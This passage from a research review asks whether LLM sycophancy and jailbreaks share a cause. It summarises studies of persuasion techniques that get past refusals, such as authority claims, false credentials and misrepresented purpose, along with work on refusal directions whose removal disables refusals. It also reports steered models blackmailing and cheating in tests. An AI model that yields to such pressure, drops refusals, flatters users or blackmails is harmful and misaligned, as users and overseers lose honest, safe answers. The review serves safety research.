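The model should therefore change its answer, even though the user gave no argument. If it had started 95% sure of A, B would have only a 17% chance of being correct by the same calculation, and the model should stay with A. With two possible answers, the model should switch only if the user's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its original answer.

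Suppose the user adds, "I'm a professor in this field." Whether this should move the model further depends on how often experts and non-experts say such things. Imagine that half of users are real experts, who are right 95% of the time, and the rest are right 65% of the time, which gives the same 80% overall. The table shows how strong the claim is as evidence under three assumptions about how often each group makes it.

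| Experts who claim expertise | Non-experts who claim it | Accuracy of users who claim it | Model's probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 73% |
| 60% | 20% | 87.5% | 82% |
| 30% | 0% | 95% | 93% |

In the first row, honest and dishonest users make the claim equally often, so the people who make it are no more reliable than anyone else, and the model should stay at 73%. Basta and colleagues point out that anyone can claim a credential at no cost, so such a claim tells the listener little if the speaker might gain from misleading them. In ordinary conversation, the second row is probably closer to the truth because most people have no reason to lie about their job, but people attempting a jailbreak have a strong reason to lie.

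The stakes also differ. Suppose that answering a dangerous question does 1 unit of good if the user is honest and 1,000 units of harm if not. Answering is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people who ask are malicious. If the figure is 1 in 100, and honest users give a credential five times as often as malicious ones, then about 1 in 500 of the users who give it are malicious, and the model should still refuse. So a credential that justifies changing an answer about geography can fail to justify helping with a poison. A model that changed its geography answer but refused to help with the poison would be behaving sensibly, although a study that counted every concession as sycophancy would count the changed answer as a failure.

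### Do models weigh testimony sensibly?

Some results suggest that models treat testimony as evidence of limited value. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a hypothesis was, then added a sentence that made it more or less likely. The sentence was either presented as something the model had learned or introduced with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 test setups, the hearsay version moved the probabilities 2 to 9 percentage points less. Hearsay should move them less, but nobody knows by how much.

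Where researchers do know how much a model's confidence should change, the models do badly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then told each model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked one of the options. The stated accuracy let them compare the change in the model's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Gemma 3 12B lost confidence about 2.6 times as fast as it should have when the advice opposed its answer. Advice that agreed with its answer had nearly the right effect.

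An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question provides no useful information, so Gemma should have ignored it. But when the researchers hid Gemma's earlier answer, it usually switched unless it had been more than about 77% sure. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, seeing its earlier answer reduced how often Gemma switched after opposing advice from 85% to 39%. Since the adviser was a machine, the excess switching looks more like an overreaction to being contradicted than a wish to please the user. That overreaction has no obvious counterpart in a harmful request.

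But models do seem to give users' beliefs extra weight. *BASIL* compares how far a model's estimates move when a user states a belief with how far they move when a named third party holds the same belief. It used questions with no certain answer, such as how a negotiation would end. In all six models, the user's belief moved the estimates further. The additional effect multiplied the odds by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3.2 for a very small Llama model. It's hard to see why "I believe" should be so much better evidence than "Emma believes". Deference to a source may also differ from agreement with a user, and *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that the two aren't interchangeable.

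Basta and colleagues measured how well models distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong. They borrowed a score from signal detection theory, the study of decisions under uncertainty:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of conversations in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it concedes to one who is wrong. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A model that concedes to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones scores 1.68. A model that concedes to 90% and 70% scores 0.76, even though it accepts more corrections.

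The two GPT-6 models in the study scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. Llama gave way so often to everyone that its score means little. Even a high score doesn't prove that a model recognized the better-informed user, because the user was right only on questions the model had answered wrongly, and the model may have had weaker grounds for those answers.

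### Conformity and uncertainty

If yielding is partly inference, models should yield more when they are unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* tests this with seven models. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question up to 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

H = − Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a. This H is not the H in the d′ formula. H is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers. The researchers then asked a shorter version of the question, offered a new wrong option and told the model to keep its answer or switch. The table gives the average share of switches.

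| Subject | Model always gave the same answer (H = 0) | Answers varied (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The effect was sometimes very large. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its answers never varied and 77% of the time when they did.

The paper goes too far in calling switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attributing it to preference training. The main experiment only asked the models to consider an alternative, and no user claimed that it was right. Some models may have taken the request as a hint that they had made a mistake. The researchers also didn't test base models, so they can't say which stage of training is responsible. In a follow-up, attributing the new option to a senior economist or an attending physician generally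 increased switching. For GPT-5.4 on economics, the attribution mostly changed how switching rose with uncertainty, as one would expect if the model were treating the expert's view as evidence.

Celebi and colleagues also conclude that models comply most where they are least certain, but their example supports this poorly. The follow rate was 94% in international law, where baseline accuracy was 85%, and only 43% in elementary mathematics. A better explanation may be that a model can check a sum for itself but can't look up a treaty.

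Yang and colleagues used logic puzzles to test how much checking matters. They used software to find the fewest clues needed to disprove the user's answer. When one clue was enough, the models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations. When it took 12 or 16, they did so in 48%. On the harder puzzle questions, models gave in 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% if they couldn't. The two models retested with maximum reasoning solved nearly all of these puzzles and never gave in on any of them.

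Much apparent sycophancy disappears when the model can work out the answer, but persuasion attacks seem to work even when the model reasons. The Wharton group's prompts still raised compliance in three models with reasoning switched on. This difference is probably the strongest evidence for separate causes.

Supporters of a common root can accept that reasonable inference explains part of sycophancy and base their case on the rest. In Yang and colleagues' study, models endorsed what the user wanted in 77% of conversations about personal choices, where there was nothing to check. Maximum reasoning lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 44% to 25% but left GPT-5.6 Luna at about 90%. A common root would be most plausible when models endorse bad conduct, because that form of sycophancy is closest to a jailbreak. Flattery and threats also carry no information about the answer, so Bayes' rule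 can't justify yielding to them.

### What separate causes would predict

If the failures come from different parts of training, they should respond to different data. Removing the reward for agreement should make a model less sycophantic without raising its pressure refusal. Adding harmful requests with pleas and false credentials to the refusal examples should raise pressure refusal without changing the flip rate. Yang and colleagues' results fit the idea that developers instil rules one at a time. On contested political questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash endorsed the user's side in 51.4% of conversations and Grok 4.3 in 0.4%, although both endorsed many personal choices.

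If the mechanisms are separate, steering a model along a direction for agreement should change its factual answers but affect its refusals no more than an equally strong push in a random direction would. The random push serves as a baseline because any disturbance to a model's activations can damage its behaviour in general.

The prediction about a shared disposition is harder to test, because capable models from careful developers tend to do well on everything. Researchers would need to compare models of similar ability that refuse direct requests at similar rates, and count flips only on questions that each model can reliably answer. On the view that the failures are separate, a model's flip rate should then not predict how much its refusal rate drops under pressure. If the two were still correlated across a few dozen models, that view would be very hard to defend.

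## Do flattery, threats, authority and emotion work alike?

If one weakness causes both sycophancy and jailbreaks, the effects of flattery, threats and claims of authority should be related, though not necessarily equally strong. A model that gives way to one kind of pressure more easily than other models do should also give way more easily to the rest. The kinds of pressure that most often make models abandon correct answers should also most often make them drop refusals.

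There is fairly good evidence on how these pressures affect factual answers, but much less on how they affect refusals. The main studies comparing kinds of pressure each measured either sycophancy or jailbreaks, not both, and they differ in the models and wordings they used, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Pressure on factual answers

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, August 2026) tested five models that read images and write out their reasoning before answering. The 462 questions concerned clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs of people that invite racial stereotypes. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly without pressure. A user then pushed a wrong answer in one of five ways, either with the question or after the model had answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers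 that changed to the user's wrong one, averaged over the five models.

| How the user pushed the wrong answer | With the question | After the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| Claimed authority | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| Social consensus | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Stated belief | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Strong conviction | 24.0 | 23.8 |

The bare statement worked best even though its only social cue is that a user said it. This may be because a flat assertion looks like information about the problem, while "I believe" or "I'm certain" marks the same claim as someone's opinion. The drop from 57.9% to 24.0% shows that framing matters a great deal, although Islam and colleagues conclude that it matters less than the mere presence of pressure. But more social force doesn't necessarily make a claim more effective.

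Many of the abandoned answers may have been guesses. The models gave way most on the yes-or-no pathology questions, where their original accuracy was 53–66% and guessing would give about 50%. A model that had guessed correctly had little reason to prefer its own answer to the user's, so some of the switching on these questions is reasonable deference.

The ranking also depended on timing. Authority swayed models more than consensus did when the pressure came with the question, but less when the model had already answered. Timing made the most difference for Grok 4.2. Claimed authority swayed it on 39.3% of questions when it came with the question, but on only 1.0% when it came afterwards. A bare statement afterwards still swayed it on 31.3%, so a model can resist one kind of pressure almost completely and still be quite vulnerable to another.

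To check whether the order depended on wording, Islam and colleagues wrote three more versions of each kind of pressure and tested them on some of the questions. Measured in log-odds, the differences between kinds were about 2.1 times as large as those between wordings of the same kind. The bare statement and claimed authority remained clearly stronger than the rest. Consensus was reliably stronger than stated belief, but strong conviction wasn't reliably different from either.

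A further experiment suggests that a bare statement may influence the final answer directly, as well as through the model's reasoning. The researchers took questions on which a model had given way to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and let it answer again with the user's message still in place. This restored 79.2% of answers on the mathematical figures and 31.4% on the pathology slides. It worked least well against bare statements, with a success rate 24.6 percentage points lower than for the other four kinds of pressure.

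Yang and colleagues found much the same in their text-only conversations. The user pushed three times, more directly each time, and only the opening of each message varied with the kind of pressure. The message opened with one of eight fallacies (such as an appeal to authority or popularity), one of four emotional framings, or neither. The models adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with no opening, 12.9% with a fallacy and 13.2% with emotional framing. When the researchers compared the same models on the same questions, fallacies lowered adoption by 3.6 points and emotional framing by 3.2.

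They also measured how much each factor helped to predict whether a model would give way, using a score that is 0 for a prediction based only on the overall rate and 1 for a perfect one. The full statistical model scored 0.523. Leaving out the type of question lowered the score by 0.485, leaving out which model was answering lowered it by 0.139, and leaving out the pressure tactic lowered it by only 0.009. However, every conversation contained the same series of pushes, so the 0.009 measures only the effect of the tactic's extra words, not the effect of pushing itself. None of the tactics was flattery, and the nearest to a threat was an appeal to consequences.

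The averages also hide effects in opposite directions. When users sought approval for a personal choice, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed it 85% of the time after a joyful first push. If the user's mood then turned to despair, endorsement fell to 30%. If the user had been in despair from the start, the rate was 72% at the same point in the conversation. A sudden change of mood may mean that someone is at risk, in which case the model was right to become more careful. Emotion is therefore hard to treat purely as pressure because, like a real expert's opinion, it can also be relevant information.

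### Do the same models give way to every kind?

If a single weakness varies from model to model, the models that give way to one kind of pressure should tend to give way to others too. Average effects can't show whether they do. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested 16 models on nearly 5,000 questions about medical images. After a model answered correctly, a user applied one of seven kinds of pressure and asked it to reconsider. For each pair of pressures, the researchers then correlated how often the models changed their answers.

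Flip rates under expert correction and emotional pressure had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation between ethical or economic appeals and messages that cast doubt on the technology was 0.80. High correlations like these would be expected if the tactics exploited a common weakness. But flip rates under claimed authority had almost no correlation with those under social consensus (−0.04) and a negative correlation with those under mimicry (−0.51). Mimicry, which the paper describes as surface alignment rather than overt social influence, often produced the highest flip rates.

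The negative correlation, −0.51, is probably not reliable enough to count against a common weakness. It depends heavily on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which changed 93.9% of its answers under claimed authority and 5.9% under mimicry. Without that model, the correlation shrinks to −0.34. With all 16 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to −0.02, and that assumes the models are independent, although several belong to the same families. A revised version of the paper also prints −0.51, but its new flip rates give a correlation of about +0.45. The correlation between expert correction and emotional pressure is much more robust, at about 0.77 with the new rates.

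Even the positive correlations may have arisen because all seven kinds of pressure came with a request to reconsider a correct answer. A model that tends to change its answer whenever someone questions it would have high flip rates for all seven, whether or not it responds to authority or emotion as such. Yang and colleagues' results make this plausible, since plain repetition worked at least as well as repetition with anything added. Researchers could separate this general tendency from the effects of each kind of pressure by measuring how often each model flips after a neutral request to reconsider, subtracting that rate from the others and correlating what remains.

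Guo and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt that tells the model to set aside social content and answer only from the image. Among the cases where pressure had made a model fail, the prompt preserved the correct answer 55.0% of the time under ethical or economic appeals, but only 20.3% under expert correction and 17.7% under mimicry. These uneven results suggest that failing to ignore social cues isn't the only problem. But an expert's correction reads much like medical content, so a model may have trouble deciding which words to set aside.

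### Different routes inside one model

The most detailed evidence that pressures differ comes from *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, July 2026), a study of one model, Gemma 2 9B. The model had to respond in character to 948 short situations, written by GPT-4o mini, that put someone under one of eight kinds of pressure. Three of the characters were sycophantic. One wanted warmth and harmony, another sought approval through charm, and the third avoided conflict by agreeing. There was also a neutral character and a bluntly honest one.

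In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private worries about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters thanked the doctor and kept quiet about the worries. The neutral character also thanked the doctor, but then asked about the treatment plan.

A language model scored the replies on six scales from 0 to 1, and the sycophancy index is the average of those scores. The neutral character scored about 0.35, and the sycophantic ones scored between 0.79 and 0.99 depending on the pressure. Flattery and appeals to status produced the highest scores, up to 0.99 for the charming character. Moral reframing, which presents going along as the decent thing to do, produced the lowest scores for all three characters. Every situation contained some form of pressure, so the comparison shows only that moral reframing was the weakest kind. It might still increase sycophancy compared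 with no pressure, so the comparison doesn't establish Jain and colleagues' claim that moral reframing suppresses sycophancy.

Flattery may rank first partly because one of the six scales measures how much the reply flatters the other person. People tend to return compliments, so praise could raise the index without making the model any less honest. A rise of 0.3 on one scale adds only 0.05 to the average, but that could still reorder kinds of pressure with similar scores. The situations also have no answer key, and a character who graciously accepts praise hasn't necessarily said anything false.

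The researchers then looked for differences in the activations. For each situation, they subtracted the activations of the neutral character from those of a sycophantic one, which leaves only the shift that the character causes:

δ = h(sycophantic character) − h(neutral character)

From layer 14 of the model's 42 onward, a simple classifier could tell the three kinds of sycophancy apart perfectly. A language model that read only the replies picked the right character from five options 57.8% of the time. The main evidence that different pressures work differently inside the model is that flattery mostly shifted the activations along directions specific to the charming character, while group pressure engaged directions specific to the warm and conflict-avoiding ones.

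But the routes overlap a lot. About 40% of the variation in the shifts lay along directions that the three characters shared almost exactly. The researchers also tested 96 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Of these, 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the other two, and none were specific to either of those two. Removing a character's own directions had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. The model therefore seems to represent the three kinds of sycophancy differently but produce them through largely shared mechanisms.

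It is also unclear how far these results apply when the model isn't playing a character. When it had no character instructions, a classifier still identified the kind of sycophancy a situation was meant to provoke with 96.7% accuracy. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have relied on wording, since a situation about a compliment uses different words from one about a disapproving group. Their results show that Gemma represents the kind of pressure applied, but not that each kind causes agreement in its own way.

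Guo and colleagues measured how much attention their models paid to the social words in a message. Claimed authority raised it most, from 0.045 to 0.083, while mimicry raised it only from 0.046 to 0.060. Yet mimicry was among the most effective kinds of pressure, so the attention a cue attracts doesn't reliably predict how much it will change the answer. This is a reason for caution about inferring causes from internal measurements.

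### Persuasion against refusals

For refusals, the broadest recent comparison outside the Wharton group's work is *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026). It rewrote 300 harmful questions using six persuasion techniques and translated the rewrites into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, giving 7,200 prompts. It tested them on five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. A language model rated each reply, and only the two highest harm ratings counted as a successful attack.

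Citing an authority was the most effective technique, with an average attack success rate of 70.5%. The rate was 69.1% for logical appeals, 67.6% for misrepresenting the purpose of the request, and 66.5% for anchoring, which opens with a neutral fact that influences the response to what follows. Confirmation bias, in which the user invites the model to agree with an existing belief, had the lowest rate at 57.3%. These rates include requests that the models would have granted if asked plainly.

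Authority therefore ranks high in both settings, as the strongest technique here and second only to the bare statement in Islam and colleagues' single-prompt test. This is limited support for a common weakness, because authority beat logical appeals by only 1.5 points, and a logical appeal isn't social pressure. Citing a respected institution can also make a dangerous question look like legitimate research, as the famous scientist may have done in the Wharton prompts.

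The low success rate for confirmation bias suggests the opposite. Inviting a model to confirm what the user already believes is close to the standard test for sycophancy, yet here it was the least effective way to get past a refusal. If jailbreaks worked simply because models tend to agree with the user, it should have been one of the most effective. But the low rate may instead reflect how replies were scored. A question that asks for confirmation can get a short reply with little usable detail, which the rating system would count as a failure even if the model had agreed.

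As with factual answers, the model mattered more than the technique. Success rates for these five techniques ranged from 31% to 48% for Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, and from 57% to 82% for the other four models. But Nanda may have looked safer partly because it was worse at some languages. Its average rate was 68.3% in Hindi and 23.2% in Punjabi, and Mondal and colleagues warn that a low rate can reflect weak or incoherent replies. A correlation between models' refusals under different techniques would have the same problem, because a model that writes poor Punjabi would appear to resist all six.

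### Threats and tips

Researchers know less about threats than about any other common kind of pressure. The Wharton group's 2025 report *I'll Pay You or I'll Kill You, but Will You Care?* added threats or offers of a tip to difficult multiple-choice questions and measured whether models from OpenAI and Google answered more accurately. In general, neither significantly changed overall accuracy. Some prompts helped on individual questions and hurt on others, with no obvious way to predict which.

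This result bears on whether threats improve a chatbot's answers, but it is weak evidence about sycophancy or jailbreaks. The threats were meant to get good answers, whereas threats in a sycophancy test push the model toward a particular wrong one. The questions were also harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse. A model might answer no better when told to try harder and still give in when someone threatens it for saying no.

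Other studies come close to testing threats. Jain and colleagues' situations included social consequences and the risk of conflict, and these produced less sycophancy than flattery did. But the consequences fell on a character in a scene, often set in a workplace or a friendship. The threats may also have been weak, like many of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' hostile messages.

The gap in evidence is wider for refusals. Neither the Wharton group's seven principles nor Mondal and colleagues' six techniques include threats, so those comparisons can't show whether threats work better or worse than authority, praise or distress. The tipping report can't fill the gap, because threats could affect accuracy on exam questions and willingness to help with something harmful differently.

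A good test would also need to separate threats from information about what is at stake. If a user threatens to hurt someone unless the model answers, the threat changes the likely consequences of refusing. A model that complies may have misjudged how to prevent harm rather than given in to intimidation. Threatening to leave a bad review avoids this problem, because the review doesn't affect whether the request is dangerous. The control could mention bad reviews without threatening one. Researchers could then use the same pair of messages on questions the model reliably answers correctly, which would give the first direct comparison of threats across sycophancy and jailbreaks.

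### Emotion and distress in the model

The emotions discussed so far are the user's, but models also represent emotions internally, whether or not they feel anything, and pressure might work through those representations. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) identifies activation directions for many emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. Steering it towards positive emotions, such as happiness and love, made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it harsher.

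These results fit the idea that flattery and threats have different effects. A compliment might evoke the positive emotions that go with agreement, and a threat might evoke the desperation that goes with cheating. But the researchers changed the model's activations directly, so the steering results don't show that a user's compliment or threat would change them enough to affect its behavior. Blackmail and cheating also differ from jailbreaks, because they are things the model's users don't want, whereas a jailbroken model gives the user what they asked for. Desperation could even make a model less compliant, if it makes the model pursue its own goals.

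*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) examined another kind of pressure, in which users keep telling a model that its answers are wrong. Google's Gemma and Gemini models often expressed frustration or despair, while models from other developers rarely did. Gemma's base version was no more prone to this than comparable base models, which suggests that the difference arose in later training. A small amount of further training against frustration largely removed it.

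There is some evidence that expressing distress and giving way don't go together. In Islam and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash was the least sycophantic of the five models when the pressure came with the question, switching to the user's answer 17% of the time on average. When the user pushed back after it had answered, its rate was 24%, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison between distress and capitulation is loose, because the studies used different model versions and neither measured both in the same conversations. Gemini 3 Flash can also be firm on a question about a clock face but very accommodating about a user's life. In Yang and colleagues' study, it endorsed users' personal choices 99.5% of the time, more than any other model.

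None of this shows how distress affects refusals. A frustrated model might grant a harmful request to end an argument, or it might refuse everything. The obvious experiment is to reject a model's answers to harmless puzzles until it shows frustration, then ask for something it would normally refuse. A second group would solve the same number of puzzles but have its answers politely accepted. If the rejected group complied more often, distress alone would make models more likely to grant harmful requests, even when the requests themselves applied no pressure.

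### Why is praise strong in one case and weak in the other?

The clearest difference between sycophancy and jailbreaks is the effect of praise. Flattery was one of the strongest triggers of sycophancy in Jain and colleagues' study. In Meincke and colleagues' *PNAS* experiment, the principle that covers praise was one of the least effective at overcoming refusals, with an effect of 7 points. People who think the two failures have separate causes can argue that a common weakness shouldn't produce such different results.

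Part of the gap could come from different starting rates, since the same multiplier on the odds adds many more percentage points to a rate near 50% than to one near zero. But if two pressures start from the same rate on a given task, the one that multiplies the odds more will also raise the rate more, so differences in starting rates between tasks can't reverse their order. Flattery was stronger than group conformity in Gemma's role-plays, but against refusals, praise multiplied the odds by 1.5 and social proof by 2.4. This reversal involves only one pair of pressures. Praise and authority were nearly tied against refusals, and the commitment principle, which had the largest effect there, has no counterpart among Jain and colleagues' eight kinds of pressure.

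Wording could account for the reversal, and it's possible to estimate roughly how likely that is. Imagine that each kind of pressure has exactly the same true strength on both tasks, and that two studies each use one wording per kind. If the standard deviation between kinds is k times the standard deviation between wordings, the correlation between the two studies' results should be about

k² / (k² + 1)

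With Islam and colleagues' ratio of 2.1, the expected correlation is 0.82, and a change from strongest to near-weakest would be unusual. But that ratio comes from factual questions, and the unusually strong bare statement probably inflates it. Geng and colleagues found large differences between cues that used the same strategy. If wordings vary as much as kinds do, k is 1 and the expected correlation falls to 0.5, so a reversal could easily happen. Averaging four wordings per kind would raise the correlation to 0.8.

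The two studies also measured very different things. The Gemma replies came from characters who were supposed to be agreeable, in scenes where agreeing usually had no downside. The refusal tests measured whether real assistants would help with regulated substances, which their developers had trained them not to do. Those assistants sometimes identified flattery as a tactic, which may be more likely when the request itself is suspicious. Praise from a kindly doctor in a story gives much less reason for suspicion.

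So the mismatch is weak evidence for separate causes, and differences in wording and measurement seem the better explanation for now. It may not even be a mismatch between sycophancy and jailbreaks. Islam, Yang and Guo and their colleagues all left flattery out of their tests, so their results don't show whether praise makes models abandon correct answers. If praise had as little effect on correct answers as on refusals, it would mainly affect replies in which being agreeable doesn't require saying something false or harmful.

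## Do the two failures share machinery inside the model?

Similar behaviour is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, so researchers have to look inside models whose weights are public and compare the activation directions and components behind each failure. There is now a good deal of interpretability work on sycophancy and on refusal, but very little of it covers both in the same model, and almost none covers refusals that break down under social pressure.

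### Finding a direction by subtraction

Most of these studies find directions by subtracting one average of activations from another, a method called the difference of means. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and a researcher recorded a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of two questions.

| | Sycophantic | Independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 3) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
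| Question 2 | (6, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, −1) |
| Average | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

The sycophancy direction is (3, 1). Researchers compare it with another direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the refusal direction were (−1, 3), the cosine would be 0, and steering towards sycophancy would not move the model along the refusal direction. If the refusal direction were (−2, 1), the cosine would be about −0.71, and the same steering would also push the model away from refusing.

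Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a change along the direction, but not that the model uses that direction without steering. The first number in the example might track a warm tone that accompanies agreement without causing it. A large enough change could then produce agreement through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

A better test is to take a sycophantic run and replace only its position along the direction with the value from the matching independent run. For question 1, this changes the state from (4, 3) to (1.3, 2.1), whereas the full independent state is (2, 0). If the swap removes most of the sycophancy, the model was relying on that direction, and if it removes little, most of the cause lies outside it.

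### Refusal and sycophancy in one model

The best-known direction of this kind is for refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. According to the summary in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), adding the resulting direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones but did not damage their general abilities.

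Later research has found several refusal directions and has partly separated recognising harm from refusing. That separation could help settle whether a persuasion attack stops the model from recognising the harm or only weakens the refusal. Wang and colleagues, who also injected a sycophancy feature during training, point out that researchers would need an independent measure of recognition to show that a model recognised the harm and complied anyway.

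Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied refusal and sycophancy in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between components that reproduce a behaviour or an internal signal. For refusal, a connected circuit of 699 out of 260,956 connections was enough to reproduce the model's position along the refusal direction at layer 15.

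They then disrupted a different and larger set, the 3,000 connections that scored highest for importance. The log-odds of refusing, measured at the end of the prompt, fell from 4.9 to −9.7, which turns near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance. Restoring only the position along the refusal direction brought the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the loss. Disrupting random sets of the same size made almost no difference. So by this measure, a single number per token carried nearly all of the refusal signal that the disruption removed. They didn't test whether restoring it also brought back refusals in full replies.

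The results for sycophancy were less clear-cut. The researchers instructed the model either to be sycophantic or not to be, and measured how far this shifted its preference between a sycophantic answer and a normal one. Swapping only the state's position along the sycophancy direction at layer 20 removed 29.7% of the shift. Swapping the rest of the state removed 48.5%, and swapping the whole state removed 80.8%. Yet steering along the same direction roughly halved the model's average sycophancy score, from 80.2 to 38.7, and 2,998 connections carried nearly all of that effect. The direction therefore gives strong control over sycophancy, although it accounts for less than a third of the shift caused by the instructions.

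Refusal and sycophancy could share machinery even though only refusal has a compact circuit. Rebuilding a sycophancy direction at layer 15 took a connected set of 16,451 connections, drawn from the same 260,956 candidates as the 699 for refusal. The larger set could contain all 699 or none of them. If the sets were unrelated, about 44 connections would be in both by chance. The study's five research questions don't cover this overlap. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also warn against comparing the sizes of circuits found under different conditions, and the two searches started from different disruptions.

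The choice of behaviours also limits what the comparison could show. The model was sycophantic because it was instructed to be, and the harmful requests it refused contained no flattery or pleading. Even a large overlap might reflect machinery for following instructions rather than for giving in to social pressure.

### Directions for agreement and praise

There may be more than one kind of sycophancy to compare with refusal. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used sums and simple factual questions that the models could answer. It varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply contained praise, and found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

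In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions for agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, although the directions partly realigned after layer 30. A possible explanation is that the model first represents agreement in general and only later represents whether the claim is true. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Four other models showed a similar overall pattern.

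The main steering test can't show whether sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate mechanisms or share one. The behaviours seem separate because, on average across Qwen's layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and changed the next most affected behaviour by only 1.0. But the unsteered model already accepted nearly all correct claims and rejected nearly all wrong ones, so a general push towards agreement could increase only sycophantic agreement, and a general push towards disagreement could reduce only genuine agreement.

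The separation of praise is more convincing, because steering towards praise could have raised sycophantic agreement and mostly didn't. In a harder test, based on common misconceptions, the model accepted many false claims before any steering. Steering towards sycophantic agreement then had 4.5 times as much effect on its target as on any other behaviour. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. These results support partly separate control of the two kinds of agreement, though less cleanly than the main test appears to.

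*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that steering can easily reduce agreement in general. Buchan had users take each side of a topic in separate conversations with Llama 3 8B, saying, for example, that cats are better than dogs or that dogs are better than cats. On seven topics, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering along the difference between disagreement and agreement cut its agreement on those topics from 93% to 9%, but also cut its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by about a fifth, to 72%.

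The model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement, so they contained the information needed to target only one. The steering direction affected both, which isn't surprising, because Buchan calculated it from all kinds of agreement. In a test with only false claims, the whole change would have looked like a reduction in sycophancy.

### A direction that failed on new questions

Some apparent directions are statistical accidents. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tried to use a model's activations just before it replied to a user's pushback to predict whether it would abandon a correct answer. They scored each candidate direction by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen capitulation above a randomly chosen firm answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and they decided in advance that a usable direction should score at least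 0.70.

In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to find it but 0.53 on held-out questions. Each reply was represented by 1,536 numbers. With so few replies, subtracting the averages of almost any two groups gives a direction that appears to separate them. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama 3.2 1B. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back at all, so it could find a direction when there was one.

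This is a good reason to distrust a direction that researchers have tested only on the examples that produced it. If a sycophancy direction fits those examples only by chance, comparing it with a real refusal direction would be meaningless. The models may still have an internal sign of capitulation, but it might require several directions, appear elsewhere in the model or emerge only in larger models.

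### Sycophancy and conformity as one process

The broadest claim that social pressure has common machinery comes from Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*. They argue that sycophancy and conformity are the same process. In their experiments, sycophancy means accepting a wrong answer from one authoritative user, and conformity means accepting one from three agents who agree. They describe the process as a competition between two signals:

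I = L(truth | neutral) − L(lie | neutral)

S = L(lie | pressure) − L(lie | neutral)

L is the logit, the raw score a model assigns to an answer before converting scores into probabilities. I is how far the true answer's score exceeds the wrong answer's without pressure, and S is how much pressure raises the wrong answer's score. The model gives the wrong answer when S > I.

Suppose the true answer scores 8 and the wrong answer 5, so I = 3. If a professor's claim raises the wrong answer's score to 7, then S = 2 and the model keeps its answer. If three agreeing agents raise it to 9, then S = 4 and the model switches to the wrong answer.

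This usefully describes the outcome, but it is nearly true by definition. If pressure doesn't change the true answer's score, the wrong answer overtakes it exactly when S > I. The same would hold for any text that raised the wrong answer's score, including a misleading document with no social content. A good fit would therefore be weak evidence for a special process of social compliance.

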